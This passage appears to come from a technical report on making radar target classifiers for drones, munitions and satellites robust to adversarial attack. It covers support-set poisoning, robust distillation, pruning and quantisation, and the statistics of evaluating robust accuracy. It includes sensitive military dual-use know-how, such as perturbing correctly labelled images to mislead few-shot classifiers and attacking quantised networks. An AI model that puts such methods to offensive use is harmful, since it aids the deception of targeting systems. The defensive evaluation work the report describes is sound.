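Checking labels does not catch images that have been deliberately altered but are still correctly labelled. *FCert* (2024) describes an attack that slightly perturbs a correctly labelled support image until its features match those of a chosen query image. The classifier then tends to give the query image the support image's label. The adversary may not need a specialised attack. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) found that ordinary adversarial examples placed in the support set transferred to other classifiers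 about as well as perturbations designed to poison it.

One defence compares the support images with each other, and *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) reports that this detects altered support sets well on photographs. Another, from *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025), limits the influence of any one image. It measures the distance from a query image to every support image of a class, discards the largest and smallest distances, averages the rest, and combines the result with the class name's text features. On a set of ImageNet photographs, 92% of its predictions were correct and provably could not change if an adversary altered any three support images, compared with 70% for *FCert*. The guarantee does not cover perturbed query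 images.

These defences may work less well on radar chips. Five unaltered chips of one tank from different sides can look very different, so a similarity check could flag them as altered. Discarding the support chip with the smallest distance to the query could remove the only one taken from nearly the same angle. With a single support image, there are no others to compare it with or fall back on, so the trainer has to rely on knowing where the image came from and who has handled the file.

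## Fitting a robust model onto a small onboard computer

A classifier on a drone, munition or satellite has limited memory and power, and may have only milliseconds to identify a target. Adversarial training makes these limits harder to meet because it tends to work better with larger networks. One solution is distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to imitate a large robust one (the teacher). Another is to compress a trained network by removing parts of it (pruning) or by storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation).

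### What small networks fail to learn

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, measured how much less robust small networks are on CIFAR-10. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks with six robust training methods and counted the training images that none of the 60 could classify robustly. Out of 50,000 images, the count was 8,979 for MobileNetV2, a network for phones with about 2.3 million parameters, 5,217 for ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters), and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10 (46.2 million). This fits the theory described earlier, that robustness can require a much larger network than clean accuracy does.

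At four bytes per parameter, WideResNet-34-10 takes up about 185 MB. Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe a space-grade FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for a particular network. It has less than 5 MB (38 megabits) of on-chip memory, so it would have to read most of the weights from external memory, which takes extra time and energy.

A larger network is not always more robust on radar images. Wickramasinghe and colleagues adversarially trained AlexNet, an early photograph classifier that takes up 228 MB, and Two-Stream, a 1 MB network designed for radar. On MSTAR, Two-Stream had 83.8% robust accuracy and AlexNet had 75.4%.

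### How robust distillation works

Ordinary distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities on clean images. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl et al., 2019) found that this transfers robustness unreliably. On CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, a MobileNetV2 student reached 38.2% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18 teacher that had 44.5%, but only 21.7% with a WideResNet teacher that had 56.6%.

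Their own method perturbs the student's input but gives the teacher the clean image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\alpha t^2 D\left(S^t_\theta(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\right)+(1-\alpha)\,L\left(S^t_\theta(x),\,y\right)\right]$$

$S_\theta$ and $T$ are the class probabilities from the student and teacher, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The temperature $t$ divides the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even. The factor $t^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients that result. PGD chooses $\delta$ to increase the student's loss on the true label $y$. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha=1$, which removes the second term, so training uses the true label only to find the perturbation.

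With this loss, the student of the ResNet-18 teacher reached 50.2% and was more robust than its teacher. This result is less impressive because the teacher was weak. A MobileNetV2 with a fifth as many parameters reached 46.9% through adversarial training alone. The student of the WideResNet teacher reached 50.4%, a gain of 3.5 points over adversarial training.

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the true labels altogether. Their loss is

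$$(1-\alpha)\,D\left(S_\theta(x),T(x)\right)+\alpha\,D\left(S_\theta(x+\delta),T(x)\right),$$

and the attack looks for the $\delta$ that makes $D(S_\theta(x+\delta),T(x))$ as large as possible. The teacher's probabilities, which Zi and colleagues call robust soft labels, therefore guide both the attack and the training. With training time equalised, this raised a ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.7% to 51.5%.

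Progress since then has been slow. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran earlier methods with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that had 84.8% clean and 54.3% robust accuracy. The table lists clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training method | ResNet-18 student | MobileNetV2 student |
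|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 82.5% / 48.0% | 80.0% / 45.1% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 83.4% / 50.0% | 80.1% / 47.1% |
| Robust distillation, 2019 | 83.3% / 50.0% | 81.8% / 48.7% |
| Robust soft labels, 2021 | 83.0% / 51.5% | 83.1% / 50.3% |
| Collaborative guidance, 2026 | 83.0% / 52.5% | 82.2% / 50.9% |

The newest method also searches for a slightly altered image on which the teacher is at least as confident of the true class as on the original. The student is then trained on the teacher's outputs for both this image and the adversarial one. The change added about a point or less to the 2021 results.

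Part of distillation's apparent benefit comes from comparing it with basic adversarial training. Squeeze training, a stronger method that Li and colleagues also used to train the teacher, narrows the gap to 2.5 points for ResNet-18 and 3.7 for MobileNetV2. The weight perturbation method described earlier reached 50.7% without a teacher, using a network about the size of ResNet-18. An engineer should try such methods before training a large teacher.

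### Why a stronger teacher can be worse

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled several public networks into a ResNet-18 using robust soft labels. The teacher networks included three from research groups whose CIFAR-10 work appeared earlier and a less robust one from Chen and Lee.

| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
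|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% | 44.1% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 63.4% | 41.1% |
| Chen and Lee | 56.9% | 52.2% |

The student trained by the most robust teacher was 8 points worse than the one trained by the least robust teacher. It was also worse than a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, which reached 46.5% with a loss that penalises instability.

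Zi and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect and blamed teachers that were too complex for the student. The table does not support size as the main cause, because Rebuffi and colleagues' teacher is much larger than Gowal and colleagues' but produced a student that was 10 points more robust. Lee and Chung instead blame overconfident teachers. When they made one teacher's outputs more confident by mixing in true labels, the student's predictions under attack varied more from one training set to another. Robust overfitting was also worse in students whose predictions varied more.

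Their 2026 paper explains how this could happen. Suppose there are two classes, and the student gives "tank" a probability $q$ while the teacher gives it $p$. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=q-p$$

If the student cannot represent the feature that identifies a certain tank, its score $q$ stays near 0.5. A teacher with $p=1$ keeps pushing $q$ up, and the student can raise it only by memorising noise in that training image. An adversary can then exploit the memorised noise in new images. A teacher with $p=0.5$ does not push $q$ up. Lee and Chung prove that, in a two-layer network trained on artificial data, the student has a robust error of about one half or more when its teacher is confident and almost none when its teacher is uncertain.

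Results on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. Lee and Chung compared two teachers using five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, on training images that small networks could not learn robustly. The confident teacher's entropy was 0.06, roughly what results from giving one class a probability of 99%. The uncertain teacher's was 1.88, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. Students of the confident teacher averaged 40.7% robust accuracy and students of the uncertain teacher averaged 50.6%, so the choice of teacher mattered much more than five years of improvements to the loss.

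This gives a practical way to choose a teacher. The trainer adversarially trains one small network, takes its most robust checkpoint, and collects the training images that this checkpoint still misclassifies under attack. The trainer then picks the candidate teacher whose predictions on those images have the highest entropy. The candidates must already be robust, because a network that gives every class the same probability has the highest possible entropy but provides no useful information to the student.

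If only an overconfident teacher is available, the trainer can give more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain. This raised the score of the student taught by Bartoldson and colleagues' network to 50.3%, still below that of the student taught by the Chen and Lee teacher.

### What distillation needs in data

Like a generator, a teacher trained on the same few chips as the student cannot supply views or vehicles missing from those chips. It can help more if it was trained on a larger archive whose owner will share the model but not the images.

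A teacher trained on a small dataset is likely to overfit. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021), students distilled on clean images had nearly 40% robust accuracy when the teacher had trained for 20 epochs, but 0% when it had trained for 200. The trainer should therefore stop training the teacher when its robust accuracy peaks, using the cross-validation described earlier to find that point if there are too few image chips for a held-out set.

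Two methods aim to limit the damage from a teacher's mistakes. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, reduce the teacher's influence on images where it fails under attack and let the student rely partly on its own predictions. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) mixes the teacher's outputs with the true labels. Neither method solves overconfidence, since both gave about 41.8% with Bartoldson and colleagues' network as the teacher.

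An ordinary network is a poor teacher even if its clean accuracy is high. When Zi and colleagues replaced the robust soft labels with an ordinary network's probabilities, the student's robust accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.9%. This is a reason to use a radar foundation model only for pseudo-labels, as suggested earlier, rather than training the student to match its probabilities.

Lee and Chung report that a student trained on 4,839 selected images reached 44.0% robust accuracy, compared with 44.4% for one trained on all 50,000. This is weak evidence that distillation needs little data, because the teacher's overconfidence hurt the student trained on all the images, and the teacher itself had learned from the full dataset and millions of generated images. It is also unclear whether the first student trained only on the selected images, since in a related experiment they first trained the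 student on the full dataset for 90 epochs.

Training the student on the teacher's outputs for more inputs improves robustness. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled on clean images, the student's robust accuracy was 32.1% without augmentation, 37.3% with random crops, and 38.2% with crops and flips. Most of the gain came from crops, which suit radar chips better than flips do.

**Unlabelled images.** The robust soft label loss doesn't use true labels, so the student can train on unlabelled chips, though the teacher still needs labels. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) compared students and teachers of the same design. The student could beat its teacher when all the training images had labels, but did not match it when only some did. Robust accuracy also rose with the number of labelled images.

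**Generated images.** *Out of Thin Air* (2023) and *FERD* (2025) study distillation without access to the teacher's training images. This would suit a contractor who receives a robust model but may not see the classified images used to train it. *FERD* generates training images for the student and finds that using equal numbers per class leaves some classes much less robust than others. Generating more images for the weak classes improved the worst class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.4% for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. A military user should check the robustness of each vehicle class, because the average can be high even if one class is easy to attack.

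All these results come from photographs. A non-exhaustive search found no test of robust distillation on radar chips.

### Pruning and quantisation on radar chips

Wickramasinghe and colleagues compressed adversarially trained radar networks without distillation. Their pruning removes whole channels, each of which is a set of weights that produces one map of features. They repeatedly remove the channel with the highest priority,

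$$P=\frac{\text{predicted saving in time, memory or computation}}{\text{importance}+\text{a small constant}}$$

The importance score estimates how much the loss would change if the channel's output became zero. It is the output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, averaged over a batch of chips and then taken as an absolute value. Pruning stops once robust accuracy, measured with 20-step PGD after each removal, has fallen by more than 5% of its original value. For AlexNet on MSTAR, that limit would be a robust accuracy of about 71.6%.

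They then adversarially train the pruned network for ten more epochs at a reduced learning rate and convert its weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the 8-bit values are about 0.004 apart, so rounding changes each weight by at most 0.002. The table shows each network before and after pruning and quantisation:

| Dataset and network | Size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
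|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, AlexNet | 228 → 12.5 MB | 92.3% → 92.4% | 75.4% → 73.1% |
| MSTAR, Attn-CNN | 1.96 → 0.54 MB | 97.6% → 97.5% | 75.7% → 73.8% |
| MSTAR, Two-Stream | 1.01 → 0.18 MB | 94.8% → 94.1% | 83.8% → 82.5% |
| FUSAR-Ship, AlexNet | 228 → 17.9 MB | 45.0% → 44.6% | 39.0% → 39.0% |
| FUSAR-Ship, Attn-CNN | 1.96 → 0.66 MB | 54.5% → 52.8% | 42.4% → 40.7% |
| FUSAR-Ship, Two-Stream | 1.01 → 0.24 MB | 52.1% → 51.4% | 41.8% → 41.3% |

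On MSTAR, starting with a suitable small network worked better than compressing a large one. AlexNet's 18-fold reduction mainly shows how oversized it was. The compressed version is still 12 times as large as the uncompressed Two-Stream network and about 10 points less robust.

Quantisation alone lowered robust accuracy on MSTAR by only 0.4 to 0.7 points and cut AlexNet and Two-Stream to a quarter of their size, so it is a good first step.

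Robust accuracy on FUSAR-Ship was about 40% before and after compression, so model size was not the main obstacle there. The small training set may have been the main obstacle, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. On both datasets, the uncompressed networks kept 77% to 89% of their correct answers under attack, so the lower robust accuracy on ships comes mostly from poorer recognition of unaltered images.

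These figures probably overstate robustness, because 20-step PGD was the only attack used. A network trained against PGD may fail against other changes, such as the artificial bright points tested in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*. Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not say where they got the images for the checks during pruning. If the images came from the test set, the results are slightly too favourable.

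Compression can reduce a model's robustness while barely changing its clean accuracy. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues pruned Attn-CNN for speed on a smaller FPGA, clean accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 75.7% to 70.8%. The 70.8% figure is below the limit they set for pruning, though that limit applies before the final fine-tuning and quantisation.

File size is a poor guide to speed. On the same FPGA, which has resources similar to those of the space-grade chip, the quantised but unpruned AlexNet took 2.6 ms per image at 57 MB. Attn-CNN took 17.4 ms at 0.7 MB because it performs more than twice as many multiplications and the hardware handles its layers differently. Pruning for speed cut AlexNet's time to 0.5 ms and Attn-CNN's to 3.3 ms. But on a graphics card, pruning Two-Stream saved no time on MSTAR images, because standard software handles the irregular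 numbers of remaining channels inefficiently.

### An order of work for an engineer

1. Set limits for memory, energy and time per chip on the actual onboard computer. Adversarially train several small networks that could meet them, including some designed for the sensor.
2. If none is robust enough, train a larger network and either distil it or prune it. Compare the result with the best small network from step 1.
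3. Prune gradually and measure robust accuracy on validation chips that show different views or, ideally, different vehicles from the training chips.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network with adversarial training. A robust teacher could supply soft labels at this stage, though this combination still needs testing on radar chips.
5. Quantise the network, then measure its clean accuracy, robust accuracy, speed and energy use on the onboard computer.
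6. Attack the final compressed network itself. If its robust accuracy is too low, return to step 3 and prune less.

Step 6 needs care because rounding makes a quantised network's output change in small jumps, so its exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. A naive PGD attack can therefore fail even when damaging perturbations exist. The tester should compute gradients as if the rounding were absent, then check each perturbation on the 8-bit network. Perturbations computed on the full-precision version are a useful second test. The tester should also assume that the enemy has the weights, which it may recover from a crashed drone or an unexploded munition.

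## How far to trust robust accuracy from a small test set

Attacking a finished network produces a single number, such as the 75.7% robust accuracy that Wickramasinghe and colleagues measured for the uncompressed Attn-CNN on 2,425 MSTAR test chips. Let $A$ be the network's true robust accuracy on all the chips it might meet, and $\hat A$ the measured score. Then

$$\hat A = A + e + g, \qquad g \ge 0$$

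The sampling error $e$ depends on which chips are in the test set. It can raise or lower the score, and it tends to shrink as independent chips are added. The attack gap $g$ is the share of test chips that the network classifies correctly under the attack even though some allowed perturbation would cause an error. It can only raise the score, and adding chips does not reduce it. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 56.9% under PGD but 28.1% under AutoAttack had a gap of at least 28.8 points under PGD, while the sampling error on 10,000 test images is about one point.

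A confidence interval covers only $e$. If the attack is weak, the upper end of the interval is still a valid upper limit on robust accuracy, but a better attack could push accuracy below the lower end.

### What to demand of the attack

The choice of attack can change a score by 10 points or more. *SRAW-Attack* lists the success rates of eight white-box attacks on the same eight undefended MSTAR networks. On a ResNet, they range from 64.5% for a one-step attack to 79.1% for PGD. PGD is the strongest attack on only two of the networks, and five different attacks are the strongest on at least one. An evaluator should therefore run several attacks on every chip and count the chip as an error if any of them succeeds.

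AutoAttack does this automatically. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) lists its four parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss based on the gaps between class scores. This helps against very confident networks, whose ordinary loss can round to zero and leave PGD without a direction to follow.
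- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients, so it can still work on a network whose gradients are useless.

AutoAttack has no settings that a developer has to tune, so it is harder to weaken by accident. It is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It needs at most several thousand passes through the network per chip, so computing time is a poor reason to skip it on a small test set.

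Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound, so an evaluator with access to the weights should make some further checks:

- **Raise the budget until the score collapses.** At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an adversary can turn every chip into the same uniform grey. A deterministic network then gives them all the same answer, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the largest class, about 11% on MSTAR. A higher score means that the attack has failed.
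- **Add steps and random restarts.** If 100 steps give a much lower score than 20, then 20 were too few.
- **Try perturbations computed on other networks.** If these do more damage than the white-box attack, something is wrong with the white-box attack.
- **Attack the whole system, including preprocessing.** Banas and colleagues keep the 500 brightest pixels of each chip and set the rest to zero. PGD gets no gradient for the zeroed pixels, although an adversary could brighten one enough to enter the top 500.

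*Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* reports ship results that fail such checks. The adversarially trained network scored 60.47% on clean chips and in all six attacked settings (three norms, two budgets each). Another defence scored 59.3% on clean chips and 60.5% under attack, which can't be robust accuracy because robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. The cause is the transfer attack that Xu and colleagues used on both datasets. The choice of transfer attack also matters. On MSTAR, their contrastive pretraining was 1.8 points ahead of adversarial training under PGD but 3.5 points behind it under Auto-PGD, the method behind both APGD attacks.

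### Intervals for independent images

Suppose for now that the test images are independent and the attack is fixed. The usual 95% interval for a score $\hat p$ on $n$ images is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 75.7% on 2,425 images, this gives ±1.7 points.

The formula is unreliable for small test sets. If a classifier gets ten out of ten images right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true accuracy were certainly 100%. An exact method finds the accuracy $L$ at which a classifier would get all ten right only 2.5% of the time. Solving $L^{10} = 0.025$ gives $L = 69\%$, so ten out of ten is compatible with a classifier that gets three images in ten wrong. Results for a single class can rest on this few images. For example, Xu and colleagues' ship test set has ten tankers.

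The whole set has 86 images, the other 76 being 25 bulk carriers, 32 cargo ships and 19 fishing vessels. One image moves the score by 1.2 points. For a set of this size, the Wilson interval is a better choice:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The score of 60.5% is 52 correct answers out of 86, and its Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Xu and colleagues report a margin of ±3.5 points beside the score at 8/255, which equals three images and is far too narrow to cover the sampling error. The score should also be compared with the 37% that a classifier would get by answering "cargo ship" every time.

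Two recent works on testing language models support the Wilson interval. Their simulations apply here because they also cover scores that count right and wrong answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, drew many artificial test sets with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one contained it close to 95% of the time. The exact interval was somewhat too wide.

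*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for tests of 15 to 100 items. It strongly advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly redrawing the test items at random, because they were too narrow in nearly all of its small-sample simulations.

### When the images show the same few vehicles

The interval of ±1.7 points for MSTAR assumes 2,425 independent images, but they show only ten vehicles. If a network handles one view of a tank badly, it will probably handle other views of that tank badly too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outcomes (right or wrong) for two images of the same vehicle, and $m$ the number of images per vehicle. The variance of the score then grows by the same kind of factor that limited the value of extra training chips:

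$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 242 images per vehicle and an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.05, the factor is about 13. The 2,425 images then count as about 186 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±6 points. At this $\rho$, adding more images of the same ten vehicles could not raise the number of independent images above $10/0.05 = 200$.

The true $\rho$ for robust accuracy on MSTAR is unknown, but clean accuracy results from Camus and colleagues suggest that 0.05 is not extreme. Their 2022 classifier, trained on simulated chips, scored 75.3% on measured chips. Its accuracy by class ranged from 48% for the BRDM2 armoured car to 96% for the 2S1 howitzer. If each class were a single vehicle, this spread would imply a $\rho$ of about 0.1.

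Camus and colleagues trained 50 networks and tested a million combinations of ten. The scores all fell between 74.4% and 76.2%, so the choice of networks hardly matters. This narrow range can be misleading, because it leaves out the much larger uncertainty from having so few vehicles. The ten class accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so their average has a standard error of $14/\sqrt{10}$, or 4.4 points. With only ten values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives ±10 points.

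That figure reflects both differences in difficulty between classes and differences between vehicles within a class. Differences between classes are not sampling error for a user who cares about exactly these ten, but differences between vehicles are sampling error for anyone who will encounter other vehicles. With one vehicle per class, the two cannot be separated. The T72 class, which has three vehicles, shows that differences between vehicles can be large, since networks trained on one T72 scored from 65% to 84% on the others.

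Resampling by vehicle is a way to include this uncertainty without choosing a value for $\rho$:

1. Draw as many vehicles as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the images of each drawn vehicle and compute the score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Ten vehicles are too few for bootstrapping to work well. Each resample contains only 6.5 different vehicles on average, and even if vehicle accuracies follow a bell curve, the interval is about 18% too narrow. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, and MSTAR's usual test set falls below that limit when each vehicle counts as one item.

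There is also a formula for grouped data. Let $y_{it}$ be 1 if the network gets image $i$ of vehicle $t$ right and 0 if not, $\bar y$ the overall score and $N$ the number of images:

$$\text{SE} = \frac1N\sqrt{\sum_t\Big(\sum_i (y_{it}-\bar y)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum is large when the classifier gets most of a vehicle's images right or most of them wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from this formula were also too narrow with little data. In their simulations, the only reliable method was a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy and estimates how much the groups vary. This model would suit a test set of ten vehicles better than resampling. Like any method, it cannot recover information about vehicles that nobody imaged, and its results will depend partly on the assumed distribution of vehicle accuracies.

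### Comparing two classifiers on the same images

Two classifiers tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because both tend to fail on the hard images. McNemar's test uses only the images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $b$ be the number of images that only classifier A gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only B gets right. If the classifiers are equally good, each of these images is equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

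In Xu and colleagues' ship test, contrastive pretraining got 56 images right under attack and adversarial training got 52. The published results don't include $b$ and $c$, but even the most favourable split, 4 to 0, gives a p-value of 0.06 with the mid-p version of the test, which Arawjo recommends. A more realistic split of 11 to 7 gives 0.36. The ship results therefore don't show that either method is better.

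An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one image to each kind of disagreement. With $p_b = (b+1)/(n+2)$ and $p_c = (c+1)/(n+2)$, it is

$$p_b - p_c \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_b+p_c-(p_b-p_c)^2}{n+2}}$$

For the 11-to-7 split, the interval runs from −5 to +14 points. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. In Arawjo's simulations, however, Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster.

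Even with a larger test set, a small difference in robust accuracy can be uncertain. Wickramasinghe and colleagues pruned Attn-CNN for speed and measured 77.6% robust accuracy, which they describe as even better than the original's 75.7%. The difference is 46 of the 2,425 test images. If one network is right and the other wrong on 20% of the images, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points and the p-value is about 0.04. This assumes the images are independent. If correlation between images of the same vehicle doubles the variance, the p-value rises to about 0.14. A version pruned for speed on a smaller processor scored only 70.8%, which is another reason not to conclude that pruning improves robustness.

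### Training runs and the best of many

Training the same network twice on the same images gives two different classifiers, since the starting weights and the order of the images are random. This variation does not affect the score of a particular network that an army intends to field. It does affect any claim that one training method is better than another. The variance of an average over $R$ training runs is roughly

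$$\sigma_{\text{test}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{R}$$

Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 1.5 points, and the test set adds a standard error of 0.9 points, as it would with 2,425 independent images. The total standard error is then 1.7 points with one run, 1.1 with the average of five and 0.9 with the average of fifty. Averaging five runs removes most of the training noise, but adding runs does not reduce the error from the test set.

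Others could copy how Banas and colleagues report their results. They trained each network five times, showed the spread of scores over the last 20% of epochs in all five runs, and compared medians. They separately marked the best score ever reached, so a reader cannot mistake it for a typical result.

The best of several models benefits from luck, just as the best checkpoint of one training run does. Xu and colleagues compared eight defences on the 86 ship images. At 8/255, the best was 10.5 points (nine images) ahead of the worst. If all eight were equally good and any two disagreed on 20% of the images, the best would still beat the worst by about 9.7 points on average through chance alone, so the ranking could be entirely noise.

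The cleanest remedy is to choose the model on validation images and use the test set once. If researchers compare several models on the test set, they should correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number, which is stricter than necessary when all the models are tested on the same images. Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure or, with at least 30 items, the Romano–Wolf procedure.

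### How large the test set has to be

The table shows the number of test images needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two classifiers at the 5% significance level. It assumes that the weaker classifier has 75% robust accuracy and that, on a shared test set, the two disagree on 20% of images. The last two columns are for a shared test set in which outcomes for the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.05.

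| True difference | Independent images, shared test set | Independent images, separate test sets | Vehicles, with 242 images each | Vehicles, with 10 images each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,900 | 7,200 per set | 212 | 569 |
| 5 points | 630 | 1,100 per set | 34 | 91 |
| 10 points | 155 | 250 per set | 9 | 23 |

The vehicle counts are rough. Pairing may cancel some of the correlation and so reduce them, but very small counts such as 9 are optimistic because so few vehicles give a poor estimate of the variance.

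If earlier researchers published only an overall score, a new network has to be compared with theirs as if the two had been tested on different images, even when the test set is the same. Releasing the results for each image allows a paired comparison, which needs roughly half as many images.

By the same calculation, which still treats images as independent, a comparison on MSTAR's 2,425 test images could reliably detect a difference of about 2.5 points. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) tests a radar defence on 500 MSTAR chips, 50 per class, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5.6 points overall. A score of 75% on one class's 50 chips has an uncertainty of about ±12 points. A comparison on the 86 ship images could reliably detect only differences of 13 points or more.

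Someone planning a collection should include more vehicles rather than more images of each. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 910 images with 91 vehicles and ten images of each, but more than 8,000 with 34 vehicles and 242 images of each. A radar team may not be able to get 91 tanks, but photographs of many different vehicles are easier to find.

Some test sets are smaller than they have to be. Wickramasinghe and colleagues took 4,006 test images from FUSAR-Ship, while Xu and colleagues took 86 from the same dataset, although the two teams chose different classes. If the images are independent, using 4,006 of them reduces the sampling error to about ±1.5 points. The classes are badly unbalanced, however, so the average of the class accuracies should accompany the overall score.

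### What US military guidance requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of systems that use AI. Several of its rules bear directly on robust accuracy:

- Testers must keep an independent test set that developers never see and that has no instance in common with the training, validation or ordinary test data.
- Survivability and lethality testing must include evasion, the manual's term for deliberately deceiving a system into producing wrong results.
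- Testers should help shape contracts so that they get access to the model's architecture and trained parameters, which a white-box attack needs.
- The evaluation has to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for other hardware.
- Test plans have to allow for the fact that repeated training on the same data can produce different models.

The manual sets no minimum test size. It calls for the independent test set to grow until it covers the relevant operating conditions "with statistical significance", but that phrase has no definite meaning until someone states how large a difference the test should detect.

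The rule against common instances would also allow MSTAR's test chips, even though they show the same vehicles as the training chips. Testers can prevent this by treating each vehicle, rather than each chip, as an instance. The manual comes close to this when it suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data.

According to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, manuals set out what testing is required and guidebooks explain how to do it. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

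### A reporting checklist

1. **Test data.** Give the number of images, individual vehicles, sites and separate recordings in each class, and state which vehicles and sites also appear in the training data.
2. **Threat.** State the norm, the budget and how echo strength or temperature became pixel brightness. Report scores at several budgets, for example 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.
3. **Attack.** Name every attack, with its steps and restarts, and state whether it used the tested network's own weights. Count an image as correct only if it survives all of them, and include the result at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.
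4. **Scores.** Give clean and robust accuracy as counts as well as percentages, overall and for each class, next to the score of a classifier that always gives the most common answer.
5. **Uncertainty.** Give a Wilson interval that treats the images as independent and a second interval that treats the vehicle as the unit. With fewer than about 15 vehicles, list the score for each one.
6. **Comparisons.** Publish the number of images that only one of the two classifiers gets right, in each direction, with an interval for the difference.
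7. **Training runs.** Train at least five times, and report the median and the range.
8. **Selection.** State how many models, settings and checkpoints were tried and which images decided between them.
9. **Raw results.** Release a file with one row per test image, giving the vehicle, the true class and the network's answers with and without the attack. If the images are secret, the rows can use code names.
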